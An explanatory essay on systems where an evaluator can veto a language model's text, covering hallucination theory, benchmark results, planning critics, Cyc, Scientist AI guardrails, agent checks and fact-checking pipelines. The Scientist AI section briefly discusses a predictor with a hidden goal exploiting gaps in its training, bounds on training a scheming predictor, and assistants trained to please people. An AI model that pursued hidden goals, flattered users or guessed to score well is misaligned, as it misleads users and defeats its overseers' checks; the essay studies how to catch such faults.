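# Separating truth evaluation from text generation: how a veto over a language model is built, and where it fails

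## What a generator with a veto is

A generator with a veto is a computer system in which one component, the generator, writes text and another, the evaluator, can block it. The generator is a language model like those behind ChatGPT and Claude. The evaluator judges whether each piece of text from the generator (a candidate) is true or, for something like a step in a proof, valid. A negative verdict blocks the candidate. Engineers build such systems because language models write false statements as fluently as true ones, so a reader cannot tell them apart from the writing alone.

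One example is a system that answers short factual questions, each with one right answer, such as the capital of a country, the author of a novel or a person's birthday. The generator writes an answer, and the evaluator accepts or blocks it. In the simplest version, the user gets no answer after a block. Birthdays are the hard case. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked the model DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to reply only if it knew. In three attempts, it answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January. Kalai's birthday is in autumn, so a good evaluator would have blocked all three answers.

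### How a language model writes

A language model takes the text so far and assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. The textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) uses the opening "so long and thanks for". Its example model gives "all" a probability of 0.44 and "the" 0.33, with less for "your" and "that". To produce text, a program draws the next token at random, weighted by these probabilities, which is called sampling. It adds the token to the text and runs the model again on the longer text. If the program draws "all", the model then gives "the" a probability of 0.77. The program repeats these steps until the answer ends.

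A language model answers questions the same way. After "Who wrote The Origin of Species?", "Charles" is a probable next word because the training text contains many questions followed by their answers, and after "Charles", "Darwin" is even more probable. Because the draw is random, the same question can produce different answers, as it did with the three birthdays. Since each word becomes part of the text that the model continues from, an answer that starts with the wrong month continues as smoothly as one that starts with the right one.

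Nothing in this loop checks facts, and neither does pretraining, the first and largest stage of training. Pretraining adjusts the model to make the text in an enormous collection as probable as possible. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a lay account of the work by Kalai's group, points out that the statements in that collection are not labeled "true" or "false". Truth affects what the model learns only insofar as it makes text more likely. The model can learn the capital of France this way because thousands of documents name the same city, but it may not learn a computer scientist's birthday.

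One might hope that cleaner training text would solve this. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, prove that it would not. A model can learn from other people's birthdays what a birthday looks like, but if one person's date is missing from the data, no pattern picks it out from the other 364. Under simplifying assumptions, they show that a freshly pretrained model should err on such arbitrary facts at a rate no lower, roughly, than the share of training facts that appear exactly once. If 20% of the birthdays in the data appear once, the model should get at least about 20% wrong. (Facts seen once matter because their number is a good estimate of how much the data missed altogether, an idea that goes back to Alan Turing.)

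The proof turns the generator into a makeshift evaluator by counting a statement as valid if the model gives it more than a certain probability. Kalai and his co-authors test this evaluator on an even mix of valid statements and random errors. When wrong answers far outnumber right ones and the model's probabilities match real frequencies, the generator's error rate is at least about twice the evaluator's. So where the model's probabilities cannot separate true statements from false ones, it will write falsehoods. The bound applies only to judgments based on those probabilities, not to an evaluator with other evidence.

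Real training text also contains errors, and whether training filters them out seems to depend on whether they are random or consistent. Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, trained small models from scratch on mathematics problems that each appeared twice, once solved correctly and once incorrectly. A model that copied these frequencies would give the correct solution 50% of the probability. When the errors were random, a model with 86 million parameters gave it 59%, while three smaller ones showed no preference for it. When the errors in the main experiments all followed one consistent false rule, models of every size failed to favor the correct solution. These are tiny models trained on artificial data, and training did favor the correct solution over one false rule of a different construction, so it is only a suspicion that large models behave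 the same way. The suspicion is worrying because a popular misconception is much closer to a consistent rule than to random noise.

Later stages of training reduce errors and can teach a generator to decline to answer. OpenAI compares two of its models on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions much like those in the example system. The newer model, gpt-5-thinking-mini, declined to answer 52% of the questions and got 26% wrong, while the older o4-mini declined 1% and got 75% wrong. But o4-mini was right slightly more often, 24% against 22%, and most leaderboards count only right answers, so building a generator to do well on them encourages guessing. This is one argument for having a separate component decide whether to release an answer.

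### Veto, ranking and critique

A second component can do different jobs, and the literature often calls it a "verifier" without saying which job it does. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) makes the main distinction, between ranking, which picks the best of several candidates, and verification in a stricter sense. Only verification in this sense is a veto, because it accepts or rejects each candidate on its own against a standard of correctness.

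The difference shows when every candidate is bad. Give a ranker the three wrong birthdays and it will release one of them, because one of them must score highest. A veto can reject all three and end in silence. (A ranker becomes a veto once it has a minimum score below which nothing goes out.)

The SimpleQA experiment by Kalai and colleagues tested both a veto and ranking. For the veto, a model answered each of 4,326 questions twice, then judged whether its two answers agreed. If they did, the system returned the first answer; otherwise, it gave no answer. In the ranking variant, the system always had to answer, so the model picked the better of its two answers. For Google's Gemini 3 Pro, a leading model in late 2025, the published scores work out to 71 right and 28 wrong answers per hundred questions without any check. The veto cut wrong answers by two thirds, to 9, but it also reduced right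 answers to 61 and left 30 questions unanswered. Ranking raised right answers to 73, which leaves up to 27 wrong.

In a critique, by contrast, the second component writes comments, the generator revises, and the revised text goes out whether or not the second component would have approved it. The weak point is the revision. *Feedback Friction* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gave models up to ten attempts at each problem, including trivia, mathematics and science questions. After every wrong answer, a second model that had the correct answer pointed out the error without giving the answer away. Every model improved but levelled off below the accuracy it would have reached by using all the feedback. On multiple-choice questions, models often kept returning to the same one or two options after being told these were wrong.

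Those models date from early 2025, and newer figures look better. In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026), a large model fixed 89% of the problems raised in real conversations when it had the user's feedback and 70% when it didn't. A small model fixed 53% with feedback and 26% without. Critique helps, and a system can use it alongside a veto, but not in place of one. In the experiment by Jiang's group, comments alone left some answers wrong after the tenth attempt. A commenter with the answer key and the power to block would have stopped all of them.

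### What "separate" can mean

The survey *Trust but Verify!* (V, Rathee and Anand, 2025) catalogues many kinds of evaluators, including hand-written rules, trained scorers and programs that check formal logic. Calling an evaluator "separate" can mean that it differs from the generator in its prompt, weights, training data, evidence or incentives.

The simplest way to separate evaluation from generation is to use a different prompt. The model that wrote the answer is told, in a new conversation, to judge it. The two-answer check on SimpleQA works this way. A model that lacks the right birthday tends to guess different dates, and a judge can detect the disagreement even if it lacks the date too. Such a check misses errors that the model makes every time. Zhang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *VeriHarness*, ran Claude Opus 4.8 ten times on each of a set of banking, law and consulting tasks. When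 all ten attempts agreed on a value, it was wrong 34% of the time.

It is also unclear how much a fresh conversation helps by itself. Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, planted 150 errors in 30 programs and documents and had Claude review them. On a score that combines errors found with false alarms, reviews in a new session reached 28.6% and reviews in the original session 27.1%, a gap too small to distinguish from chance. Models may also favour their own writing. *Self-Preference Is Weak or Absent in Verifiable Instruction-Following Revision* (2026) reports that this bias is clearest when a model grades the quality of free-form text, and weak or absent when it must accept a machine-verified correction. If that holds more widely, the bias should affect a model that judges essays more than one that checks facts such as birthdays.

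Different weights means a different trained model. In Song's experiment, one review by Claude plus one by OpenAI's GPT-5.4 caught 56.7% of the planted errors, against 42.7% for two reviews by Claude. The mixed pair was not significantly better than two reviews by GPT-5.4, so the gain may have come from GPT-5.4 being the better reviewer rather than from independence. Models from different developers also make many of the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors overlap more between models from the same developer, and more between accurate models than between poor ones, so models may not become more independent as they improve. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with specialised decision models and found correlated errors there too.

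Shared training data is one possible cause. If two models have read the same widespread falsehood, one will write it and the other will accept it. The kind of data also matters. *(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (Karbasi, Sous and colleagues, 2025) studies an idealised detector that sees an endless stream of true statements and must eventually settle whether a generator ever produces a false statement. It proves that no such detector exists for most collections of possible "truths". Intuitively, a statement missing from the stream so far might be false or might just not have come up yet. If the detector also sees false statements labelled as false, then detection is possible for every countable collection. The theorem guarantees success only after unlimited examples, so it gives no error rate for a real evaluator. It does suggest that an evaluator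 needs labelled examples of error, which pretraining does not supply.

For factual questions, the most important separation may be giving the evaluator different evidence from the generator. An evaluator that opens a biography can catch a wrong birthday that every model shares. Zhang and colleagues give an invented example in which three attempts report a company's revenue. Two copy 100 million from a draft, one copies 120 million from the final report, and all three label the figure in dollars when the source is in euros. Comparing the attempts exposes the wrong amount, but the evaluator has to open the source file to find the currency error. The checking procedure also mattered in their tests, where an evaluator with the same files and tools but without that procedure achieved about half the improvement.

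The easiest separation to overlook is between the generator's incentives and the evaluator's. Leaderboards reward a generator for answering, but a developer can reward an evaluator for correct verdicts, so blocking a wrong answer counts as a success. Prompting an ordinary chatbot to act as an evaluator does not automatically give it this incentive. *A practical risk framework for large language model use* warns researchers who ask chatbots for criticism that the training that makes chatbots helpful also makes them inclined to agree. Song recalls an earlier pilot in which reviewing stages that could see the previous stage's conclusions only confirmed them.

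A system can have some of these separations and lack others. VeriHarness uses the same weights, and therefore the same training data, for the generator and the evaluator, but it separates their prompts and gives the evaluator its own evidence. Two models from rival companies have different weights, but if both answer from memory, they may not be separate in many other ways.

### Two ways for the evaluator to be wrong

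However separate it is, an evaluator can err in two directions. Suppose the question-answering system produces 100 candidate answers, of which 70 are correct.

| | Accepted | Blocked | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 63 | 7 | 70 |
| Wrong answers | 6 | 24 | 30 |
| Total | 69 | 31 | 100 |

The 6 wrong answers that the evaluator accepted are false acceptances. The false acceptance rate, f, is their share of all wrong answers, here 6 out of 30, or 20%. The 7 correct answers that the evaluator blocked are false rejections, and their rate is 7 out of 70, or 10%. If t is the share of correct answers that the evaluator accepts, here 90%, then the false rejection rate is 1 − t. The share of errors among the answers that users see, here 6 out of 69, differs from both rates because it also depends on the generator.

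Neither the false acceptance rate nor the false rejection rate means much alone, because an evaluator can bring the first to zero by blocking everything and the second to zero by accepting everything. For Gemini 3 Pro on SimpleQA, the totals before and after the two-answer check imply a false acceptance rate of about a third and a false rejection rate of about one in seven. These are rough estimates because they are based on totals, not on tracking individual answers.

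Some evaluators are designed to err in only one direction. A program that checks formal proofs never accepts a wrong proof, as Stroebl and colleagues note, though it may run out of time on a correct one. Software tests and language models acting as judges can accept wrong answers, and a claim about someone's birthday has no formal proof to check.

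## The designs that have been proposed

At least four published designs let an evaluator block a generator's text, and they differ most in where the evaluator gets its evidence. LLM-Modulo, from *Position* by Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2024), checks plans with programs that contain a formal description of the task. Lenat and Marcus (2023), in *Getting from Generative AI to Trustworthy AI*, proposed checking statements against Cyc, a very large hand-written collection of common-sense knowledge. Scientist AI, proposed by Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, would learn from data how probable any statement is. *VReAct* (Afoud and Wu, 2026) first runs program checks that need little compute, then uses a language model to judge what those checks cannot decide.

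| Design | Generator | Evaluator | Evaluator's evidence | After a block | Guarantee, and what it assumes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLM-Modulo | Language model | Programs, one for each kind of error | Formal description of the task | The generator retries with a list of errors | Released plans are correct, if the description is right and the programs check every requirement |
| Cyc | Language model | Cyc's reasoning programs | Tens of millions of hand-written facts and rules | Left open | No guarantee, but a full record of the reasoning |
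| Scientist AI | Any AI system | Trained probability estimator | Data that separates facts from people's claims | No output, a simpler system or a human decision | A cautious limit on the risk, if the true theory is among those considered |
| VReAct | Language model that uses tools | Programs, then optionally a language model | The task and the text retrieved | The system redoes the stage at fault, then abstains | Every run ends in an accepted answer or a stated reason for giving none |

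### Programs that check plans

In *Robust Planning with Compound LLM Architectures*, Gundawar, Valmeekam and colleagues (2024) built LLM-Modulo for four scheduling tasks. In one, a user wants to visit up to ten European cities in a fixed number of days, taking only direct flights and reaching Oslo in time for a wedding. A program turns the request into a prompt, and the generator writes an itinerary. A first check confirms that the other programs can read it. Three more programs, called critics, check the length of each stay, the flights and whether the traveler is in the right city for each event. If every critic approves, the system releases the itinerary. Otherwise, a controller sends the failed itinerary and the critics' objections back to the generator, which writes another. After ten rounds without approval, the system stops.

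Logicians call a system sound if everything it releases is correct, and complete if it finds a correct answer whenever one exists. LLM-Modulo's soundness comes from its critics. It releases a plan only if every critic accepts it, so if no critic ever accepts a violation of its own rule, no released plan breaks a rule. This holds even if the generator writes random text, though the system would then be useless. Completeness does depend on the generator, because the critics can only approve a plan that it writes.

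An experiment with toy planning problems shows that a system with a veto can release only correct plans and still solve few problems. In Blocksworld, the task is to rearrange stacks of blocks. A program called VAL checks each plan against a formal description of the legal moves. GPT-4 alone solved about 34% of these problems. Kambhampati and colleagues report that a language model with VAL's feedback solved 82% within 15 rounds. When they gave the actions and objects misleading names, which makes no difference to VAL, the success rate reached only about 10%. The system still released only plans that passed VAL's check, but the generator rarely wrote one.

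The scheduling tasks gave a similar picture, with each system allowed ten rounds:

| Task | GPT-4o alone | GPT-4o with critics | Claude 3.5 Sonnet alone | Claude 3.5 Sonnet with critics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Travel planning on a budget | 8.3% | 23.9% | 4.4% | 25.0% |
| Multi-city trips | 3.4% | 40.0% | 39.4% | 47.0% |
| Meeting friends | 49.1% | 59.8% | 57.1% | 69.5% |
| Finding a time for a meeting | 56.1% | 83.3% | 72.9% | 88.8% |

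These success rates are out of date, since both models are from 2024. So is part of the original case for outside critics, which was that language models were bad at checking their own work. When GPT-4 judged its own solutions to a graph-coloring puzzle, it passed over correct solutions and sometimes ended with a wrong one, so it did worse than with no checking. Newer models may well do better, but the argument for soundness does not depend on how good the model is.

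The information given to the generator after a rejection made some difference. On the meeting-time task, the small model GPT-4o-mini did worse when told only that its answer was wrong than when given the full list of errors, but giving it just the first error worked about as well as the full list. In travel planning, Gundawar and colleagues deleted hotels from the prompt once a critic had ruled them out, which raised GPT-4o's success rate from 21% to 36%.

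The main weakness is that the guarantee covers only what the critics check. In the task about meeting friends, the goal was to see as many as possible, but apart from the format check, the only critic tested whether each meeting was feasible, so a plan that met too few friends could pass. Critics can also reject correct answers. The benchmark for finding a meeting time came with checking code that assumed each problem had one right answer. Some problems had several, so the researchers rewrote the code.

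If a task has a formal description, a conventional planning program may be able to solve it directly, which raises the question of why the system needs a language model. Kambhampati's group accept that the direct approach can take orders of magnitude less computation, but they argue that critics are easier to combine than solvers and can handle a wider range of problems. In NASA mission planning, for example, several people and programs each certify only that a plan raises no problems in their own area.

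Someone still has to write the formal description. In LLM-Modulo, a human expert does this once for each domain with help from a language model, and the critics won't catch any mistake that the expert misses. Writing a description is manageable for flights and hotel rules, but nobody has a formal description of the world in general. Cyc is the most ambitious attempt at one.

### A hand-written store of common sense

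Doug Lenat's team spent four decades and about 2,000 person-years writing down common knowledge for a system called Cyc, such as the fact that each animal has its own head. Cyc combines these rules to reach conclusions that nobody entered, such as how many thumbs Abraham Lincoln's great-grandmother had. It records every step behind each conclusion and the origin of every fact used. A person reviewing a blocked candidate could therefore see exactly which rule it broke, which is much harder with a language model's verdict.

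Lenat and Marcus listed several ways to combine Cyc with a language model, and the first was to use Cyc to reject false statements. They only sketched this idea, suggesting that each system could argue against what the other had said, and did not say what should happen after a rejection. Their other suggestions included using Cyc to filter falsehoods out of training data and to generate true statements for a language model to learn from.

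Cyc's verdicts are also weaker than those of a program like VAL, because nearly all of Cyc's rules have exceptions. Lenat and Marcus give the example of Fred, a Spaniard who lives in Vitoria. Most Spaniards speak Spanish at home, but in the example most residents of Vitoria speak Basque. Cyc applies the more specific rule and concludes that Fred speaks Basque. If Fred speaks Spanish, a veto based on that conclusion would block a true statement.

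A bigger problem arises when Cyc has no argument for or against a statement. DeepSeek-V3 gave three birthdays for Kalai, including 3 July and 15 June. Common sense rules out a birthday that would make someone older than their mother, but these two dates are equally plausible. Cyc could judge them only if someone had entered Kalai's real birthday. Releasing every statement that Cyc cannot refute will let many arbitrary falsehoods through, while releasing only statements that it can support will block most of the correct statements a language model can make. Lenat and Marcus acknowledge that Cyc's knowledge is often not broad or deep enough.

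Before Cyc can judge a sentence, something also has to translate it into Cyc's formal language. When the team asked GPT-3 to translate a question about whether someone had touched a blue object in Paris on a certain date, it produced a translation in which the date touched the object. GPT-3 is an old model, so this is probably less of a problem now. Access to Cyc hasn't obviously improved. *Building Trustworthy AI by Addressing its 16+2 Desiderata with Goal-Directed Commonsense Reasoning* (2025) describes Cyc as proprietary and complex, with a lukewarm reception outside the company that owns it.

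### A probability and a threshold

An evaluator that learns from data doesn't need a handwritten description of the world, and if it outputs a probability, it can also indicate uncertainty. This is the idea behind using Scientist AI as a guardrail for another AI system. Scientist AI estimates the probability that a proposed action or answer breaks a safety rule under at least one plausible interpretation of that rule. If the estimate exceeds a threshold, the system blocks the output. It may then fall back on a simpler AI system or refer the decision to a person.

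The proposal is mainly about harm, but the method carries over to truth by replacing "this action will break the rule" with "this answer is false". It would do well on the birthdays. An evaluator that has no idea when Kalai was born should give each date a probability of about 1 in 365, and any sensible threshold would then block all three. It needs only an accurate sense of its own ignorance. (Whether a trained model can have one is a separate matter.)

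Bengio and colleagues' guardrail rejects questions with impossible premises. The probability of Y given X is the probability that both are true divided by the probability of X. If X is impossible, this is zero divided by zero, and no answer is better than any other. If someone asks about the character of people born on 30 February, for example, the data cannot settle the answer, so a trained estimator could output anything without being penalized. Bengio and colleagues worry that an estimator with a hidden goal could use this freedom to pursue it.

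The guardrail can also reject questions whose premises are very improbable, because small errors then change the answer a lot. If a premise has a probability of one in a million, an error of half a millionth in the fraction's numerator shifts the answer by 50 percentage points. This means the guardrail will also refuse some reasonable questions about unlikely events.

A single probability can also be badly wrong if it averages over theories that disagree. In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) consider the case where one unknown theory is correct. The other theories could outweigh it in an average, so the safe rule is to discard those that the evidence has made implausible and act on the most pessimistic prediction among the rest.

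The method ranks the theories by their probability given the data and keeps each one that holds at least a share α of the combined probability of itself and every theory ranked above it. For example, suppose three theories have probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%, and the risk that an answer is false is 1% under the first, 5% under the second and 40% under the third. The average risk, weighted by probability, is 6.1%. If α is 0.2, the method drops the third theory, and the highest remaining risk is 5%. If α is 0.05, it keeps all three, and the highest risk is 40%. With a threshold of 10%, only the 40% estimate would block the answer.

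The guarantee is that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the true risk will never exceed the highest risk predicted by any theory that is kept. It holds even if the distribution of the data changes over time. It requires α to be smaller than δ multiplied by the true theory's probability before any data came in. If that probability was one in a million and the designer wants 95% confidence, α must be below 5 in 100 million. With α that small, theories that hardly anyone would believe are kept, and any one of them can block an answer. The guarantee doesn't apply if the true theory was never on the list.

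Bengio and colleagues tested the rule on a simulated gambler who chooses among ten slot-machine arms, where the machine explodes if the payout is too large. With a small α, the guardrail blocked almost everything, so there were few explosions and little reward. With α close to 1, it rarely blocked anything and explosions were frequent. At intermediate values, it did about as well as the simple average, sometimes a bit better and sometimes a bit worse. The experiment therefore gives no strong reason to prefer the cautious rule, at least where the average is already accurate.

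Even a guardrail with access to the true probabilities allowed many explosions when its threshold accepted risks of up to 10%. Over the 25 actions in a game, a 10% risk each time adds up to a 93% chance of at least one explosion. Likewise, a long answer with 25 independent claims, each with a 10% chance of being false, has a 93% chance of containing at least one false claim.

Bengio launched LawZero, the nonprofit working on Scientist AI, in Montreal in June 2025 with $40 million from philanthropic backers, according to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*. LawZero now reports a commitment of up to $300 million from Canada and Germany. It argues for a separate system partly because developers' training gives assistants an incentive to please people. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* explains that developers would train Scientist AI's central component, the Predictor, only to model the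 world accurately.

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed version of the plan. The Predictor's training data would mark each statement either as established, for example by a measurement or a proof, or as something a particular source claimed. A myth on a thousand websites would enter the data as a thousand records of people repeating it. The Predictor would have to explain those records, and the myth being true is only one possible explanation.

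This is an attractive answer to the problem of falsehoods that every model has read, but it assumes that the truth is usually the most compact explanation of what people write. The paper leaves that assumption to be confirmed by experiment. Krestnikov's results with consistent errors give some reason to doubt it, although those small models had no labels showing who had claimed what.

The 2026 version also makes the veto more exact. Before releasing a prediction, the guardrail compares the estimated odds of harm if the prediction is released with the odds if it isn't. If release raises the odds too much, the system outputs "noprediction" instead. The paper's main theorem bounds the chance that training produces a dangerous Predictor, meaning one that would let serious harm past this check. The theorem groups all possible Predictors by how well they fit the training objective. If R is the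 largest share of dangerous Predictors in any group before training, and training can multiply that share by at most C, then the chance of getting a dangerous one is at most C × R.

Bengio and colleagues argue that both numbers should be small. Causing a serious harm would take many wrong estimates that fit together, which is unlikely to happen by accident, and training never rewards a prediction for its effects on the world. This seems a reasonable argument that hidden schemes are unlikely. It offers little to someone building a truth veto, because the theorem doesn't cover mistakes caused by too little data or computing power, such as a wrong birthday. Bengio and colleagues also describe what the labeling of the data must achieve, but they don't give a finished method for doing it.

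Tests of related systems have had mixed results. *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* (2026) examined guardrails that predict the consequences of an AI system's actions, and found that relying more heavily on the predictions did not steadily improve safety. Using them most strictly helped in some settings, but it could also stop the system from finishing its task, and it cost much more to run. *AI Safety* (2026) recommends combining Scientist AI with other, partly independent checks, which would make the veto less dependent on one estimator.

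### Cheap checks first

VReAct, the most practical of the four designs, already combines different kinds of check. It is meant for agents, which are language models that work in a loop. An agent chooses an action such as a search, reads the result and repeats this until it declares that it has finished. In the usual version of this loop, nothing outside the model can reject its work, and an agent that gets stuck continues until it runs out of steps or money.

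Afoud and Wu borrow their remedy from software engineering, where each stage of a design has its own test. They divide a task into three levels: the request, the breakdown into subtasks, and the single step. Each level has a check, and a program enforces the verdict so that the agent cannot override it. If a check rejects the work, the agent returns to the level that the check covers, where it repeats a failed step or replaces a faulty breakdown. Each level has a limited number of retries, after which the system abstains and names the level that failed.

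The checks are either gates or judges. A gate is ordinary program code that might test whether the answer to a "who" question is a person, or whether the answer appears in the retrieved text. A judge is a language model that is asked one question code cannot answer, such as whether the evidence supports the answer. Gates run first because they need no model calls.

One of the test questions shows why the level matters. The agent had to find where Ignacio Esparza was born, identify the continent, and then find the son of an Italian navigator who had explored its east coast for England. It got the birthplace right but named the wrong man as the navigator, and its next subtask was to find who had explored the east coast of that man. Each result looked fine by itself, so it passed the checks on single steps. A check on the breakdown could have caught the error without a language model, by detecting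 a person where the next subtask needed a place. The pilot had no such check because Afoud and Wu had not yet built the middle level.

The pilot used a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, on five questions that each needed four linked facts. Without checks, the agent answered none of them. With gates and no separate planning stage, it got eight of ten runs right and abstained on the other two. The second run of each question reproduced the first exactly, so the result amounts to four questions out of five. Across the whole study, gates made 24 rejections, eight of which led to a new answer that passed. Judges rejected every plan they saw. They made three other rejections, one of which led to a new answer that passed.

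These results are encouraging about the agent's ability to stop, but they provide almost no evidence that the evaluator can block confident falsehoods, because no version of the agent gave a wrong final answer. The gates may not even have caused the improvement in stopping. The versions with gates also had code that blocked the agent from repeating an identical action, and Afoud and Wu acknowledge that this alone might have prevented the endless loops.

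Gates miss any error that their code doesn't describe. All three wrong birthdays are dates, so a check for the right type of answer would accept them. A check against retrieved text would do better, unless the page also gave someone else's birthday. Judges are supposed to cover these cases, but in the pilot the judge was the same model as the agent and probably tended to miss the same errors. In informal runs with larger models, confident wrong answers did appear, and the judge rejected some that had passed every gate. Afoud and Wu suggest using a stronger model as the judge, which would be affordable because it runs much less often than the agent. They also suggest turning each error that a judge keeps finding into a new gate. In one case, the agent submitted a blank placeholder as its answer. All seven answer gates accepted it, but the judge caught it, and three lines of code were enough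 to catch that error in future.

### Separate layers without a veto

Another proposal separates truth from text generation inside a single network, using three layers. The first imitates text of every kind and learns a numerical label for each author, so that a user can ask for writing in the style of a particular person or period. The second adds one more "author", trained to be as knowledgeable and accurate as possible. The third is the assistant that most people would talk to, which uses the second layer to work out what would be helpful and harmless.

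Separating text generation and truth evaluation into different layers is attractive because it would keep each ability intact. Today's training mixes them, so an assistant's habits show up in the fiction it writes. With separate layers, the network could still write a convincing liar and, when asked, report whether the liar's claims were true. Whether training could keep the layers this distinct is an open empirical question.

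However, none of the layers can stop another, so if the assistant draws on the accurate layer and still writes something false, the false statement will go out. A developer could add a veto by having the accurate layer rate how probable each answer is and using ordinary code to withhold the improbable ones. But the evaluator would share its weights and most of its training data with the generator, so it would catch a made-up birthday only if the network could detect, when asked, that the date was a guess.

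## Deciding what the evaluator judges and on what evidence

The designers of an evaluator have to decide what counts as a wrong answer before it can block one. Papers use "true" for at least four different things, and a false answer can pass a check for any one of them.

| Target | What the evaluator checks | A false answer that passes |
|---|---|---|
| Correspondence to fact | Whether the statement matches the world, as far as the best records show | A birthday copied from an encyclopedia that has it wrong |
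| Support by a source | Whether a given document backs the statement | "Revenue was 100 million", from a draft that the final report corrected to 120 million |
| Formal validity | Whether the conclusion follows from the premises by fixed rules | "All Spaniards speak Spanish at home and Fred is a Spaniard, so Fred speaks Spanish at home", when Fred speaks Basque |
| Agreement | Whether the generator gives the same answer every time | "Sydney is the capital of Australia", from a model that has learned the popular mistake |

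Users mostly want statements that match the facts, but a program can't compare a sentence with the world directly, so it has to use a record of some kind. *A Survey on Automated Fact-Checking* (2021) observed that most research at the time treated a single source, such as Wikipedia, as authoritative. Training an evaluator on answers that people have marked right or wrong leaves the same problem to the people doing the marking.

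Searching the open web is probably the closest a program can get to checking facts. In *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025) had Claude 4 Sonnet, a strong model at the time, pick out every name, date, place and citation in a long answer, search the web for each one, and label it as supported, not supported or lacking enough information. To test the procedure, they planted 904 errors in rewritten Wikipedia passages. It caught 80.6% of the errors and wrongly flagged 15.8% of the unchanged details. In the terms used for the question-answering system, its false acceptance rate was about 19% and its false rejection rate about 16%.

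### Checking an answer against a source

Support is easier to check because the evaluator only has to compare two texts. The usual procedure is to split the answer into claims that can each be true or false on their own, then retrieve the passages most likely to bear on each claim. A model then tests whether the passages entail the claim, meaning that anyone who accepts the passages must also accept the claim. If the passages contradict the claim or leave it open, the system cuts the claim or blocks the whole answer.

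FActScore and SAFE, two widely used methods, follow this pattern. Both are slow because, as Obeso and colleagues point out, one sentence can break into tens of claims, each needing several searches and model calls.

HaluGate, built by the open-source project vLLM, is a faster version for systems whose generator can call tools such as databases. It skips retrieval and uses the tool's output as the source. In vLLM's example, a user asks when the Eiffel Tower was built. The tool returns 1887–1889 and a height of 330 meters, but the generator writes that the tower was built in 1950 and is 500 meters tall.

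HaluGate first runs a small classifier to decide whether the question calls for facts, so that a request for a poem doesn't trigger a warning about unsupported claims. The classifier was right on 96.4% of validation questions. Next, a detector reads the tool's reply, the question and the answer, and estimates how likely each token of the answer is to lack support. HaluGate joins neighboring tokens that score above 0.8 into spans, here "1950" and "500 meters". A third model tests each span for entailment and discards false alarms, which are spans that the source does support. The process typically takes 76 milliseconds, and 162 in the slowest 1% of cases, while a language model takes several seconds to write the answer.

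The detector is the weak part, with an F1 score of 59%. F1 combines the share of errors caught with the share of flags that are correct. According to vLLM, this score means that the detector misses nearly half of the unsupported material and that a third of its flags are wrong. The entailment model can reduce the false alarms, but it checks only the spans that the detector has flagged, so on these figures a veto based on HaluGate would let through close to half of the unsupported spans. vLLM gives no error rate for the three stages together. Blocking is only one of the available settings, and the sample configurations instead attach a warning that other software can read.

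If no tool has run, HaluGate has nothing to compare the answer with and marks it as unverified. It would give the correct birthday for Kalai the same mark as the three wrong ones DeepSeek-V3 produced.

When claims are numerical, a program can replace the entailment model. *SoK* (2026), a survey of formal methods in fact-checking, describes VeriFin, which looks up figures in companies' official filings and passes the arithmetic to a solver. The solver is a program that checks whether a set of logical and numerical conditions can all be true at once. VeriFin accepted none of 600 incorrect claims, while the systems compared with it accepted between 6 and 92.

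### What gets lost when an answer is split

Splitting a sentence into separate claims lets the evaluator judge each one. If a politician says that unemployment and productivity have both improved, and only one has, a verdict on the whole sentence has to be something like "half true". Two separate verdicts are clearer, and they let the system cut the false claim and keep the true one.

But claims can depend on their surroundings. *Factcheck-Bench* (2023) gives the example of a text that mentions "the other 15 realms". This implies that there are 16, but a splitter may not extract that claim because no sentence states it. Splitting can also make a true statement false. "Legend has it that the king sleeps under the mountain" may be accurate, but a careless splitter will reduce it to "the king sleeps under the mountain", and the evaluator will block it. *SoK* found no criterion in the literature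 that guarantees that splitting preserves truth, and it describes the evidence on whether splitting helps as mixed.

A text can also mislead through the order of its claims. Zheng, Lapata and Pan (2025), in *Long-Form Information Alignment Evaluation Beyond Atomic Facts*, built a test of this called MontageLie. They took 1,303 summaries of books and television episodes, had a model list the events in each, shuffled the events, and had the model write them up as though they had happened in the new order. In their example, Mike is violent towards Amy, she leaves him, and then she goes out with John. If the outing comes first, it seems to have provoked the violence, although every event in the story took place.

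Zheng and colleagues measured each evaluator by its AUC, here the probability that it scores a randomly chosen accurate summary above a randomly chosen misleading one. FActScore, which used GPT-4o-mini to check claims one at a time, got 50%, the same as guessing. GPT-4o-mini got 64% when it read each summary whole, the best result of any existing evaluator they tried. Their own method, which checks the claims and then compares the order of events with the source, got 65%.

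GPT-4o-mini is a small model from 2024, and a current model reading the whole summary would probably do better. But I don't expect a better model to fix the claim-by-claim check.

 The false part of the story is the order of events, and splitting removes it before the model sees anything.

Even a single claim can be true and misleading. "I have never lost a game of chess" is true when said by anyone who has never played, as *A Survey on Automated Fact-Checking* notes. No check on literal truth will catch this, because only the listener's inference is false.

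A trivial claim such as "Kalai's birthday falls between January and December" also satisfies every target in the table, but it gives the user no useful information. The harm depends on how the system combines its verdicts. If it releases answers in which at least 90% of the claims have support, a generator can get one wrong date released by adding nine trivial truths. Blocking an answer for any unsupported claim prevents this, but an answer made entirely of trivial truths still passes, so the evaluator also needs to check whether the text answers the question.

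In a chain of reasoning, the natural unit to judge is the step. Judging steps shows where an argument goes wrong, but a sequence of acceptable steps can still miss the goal, as happened with VReAct's question about the navigator. A cautious design would check both the steps and the whole chain, but this rejects more correct answers. If each check independently blocks 10% of correct answers, the two together block 19%.

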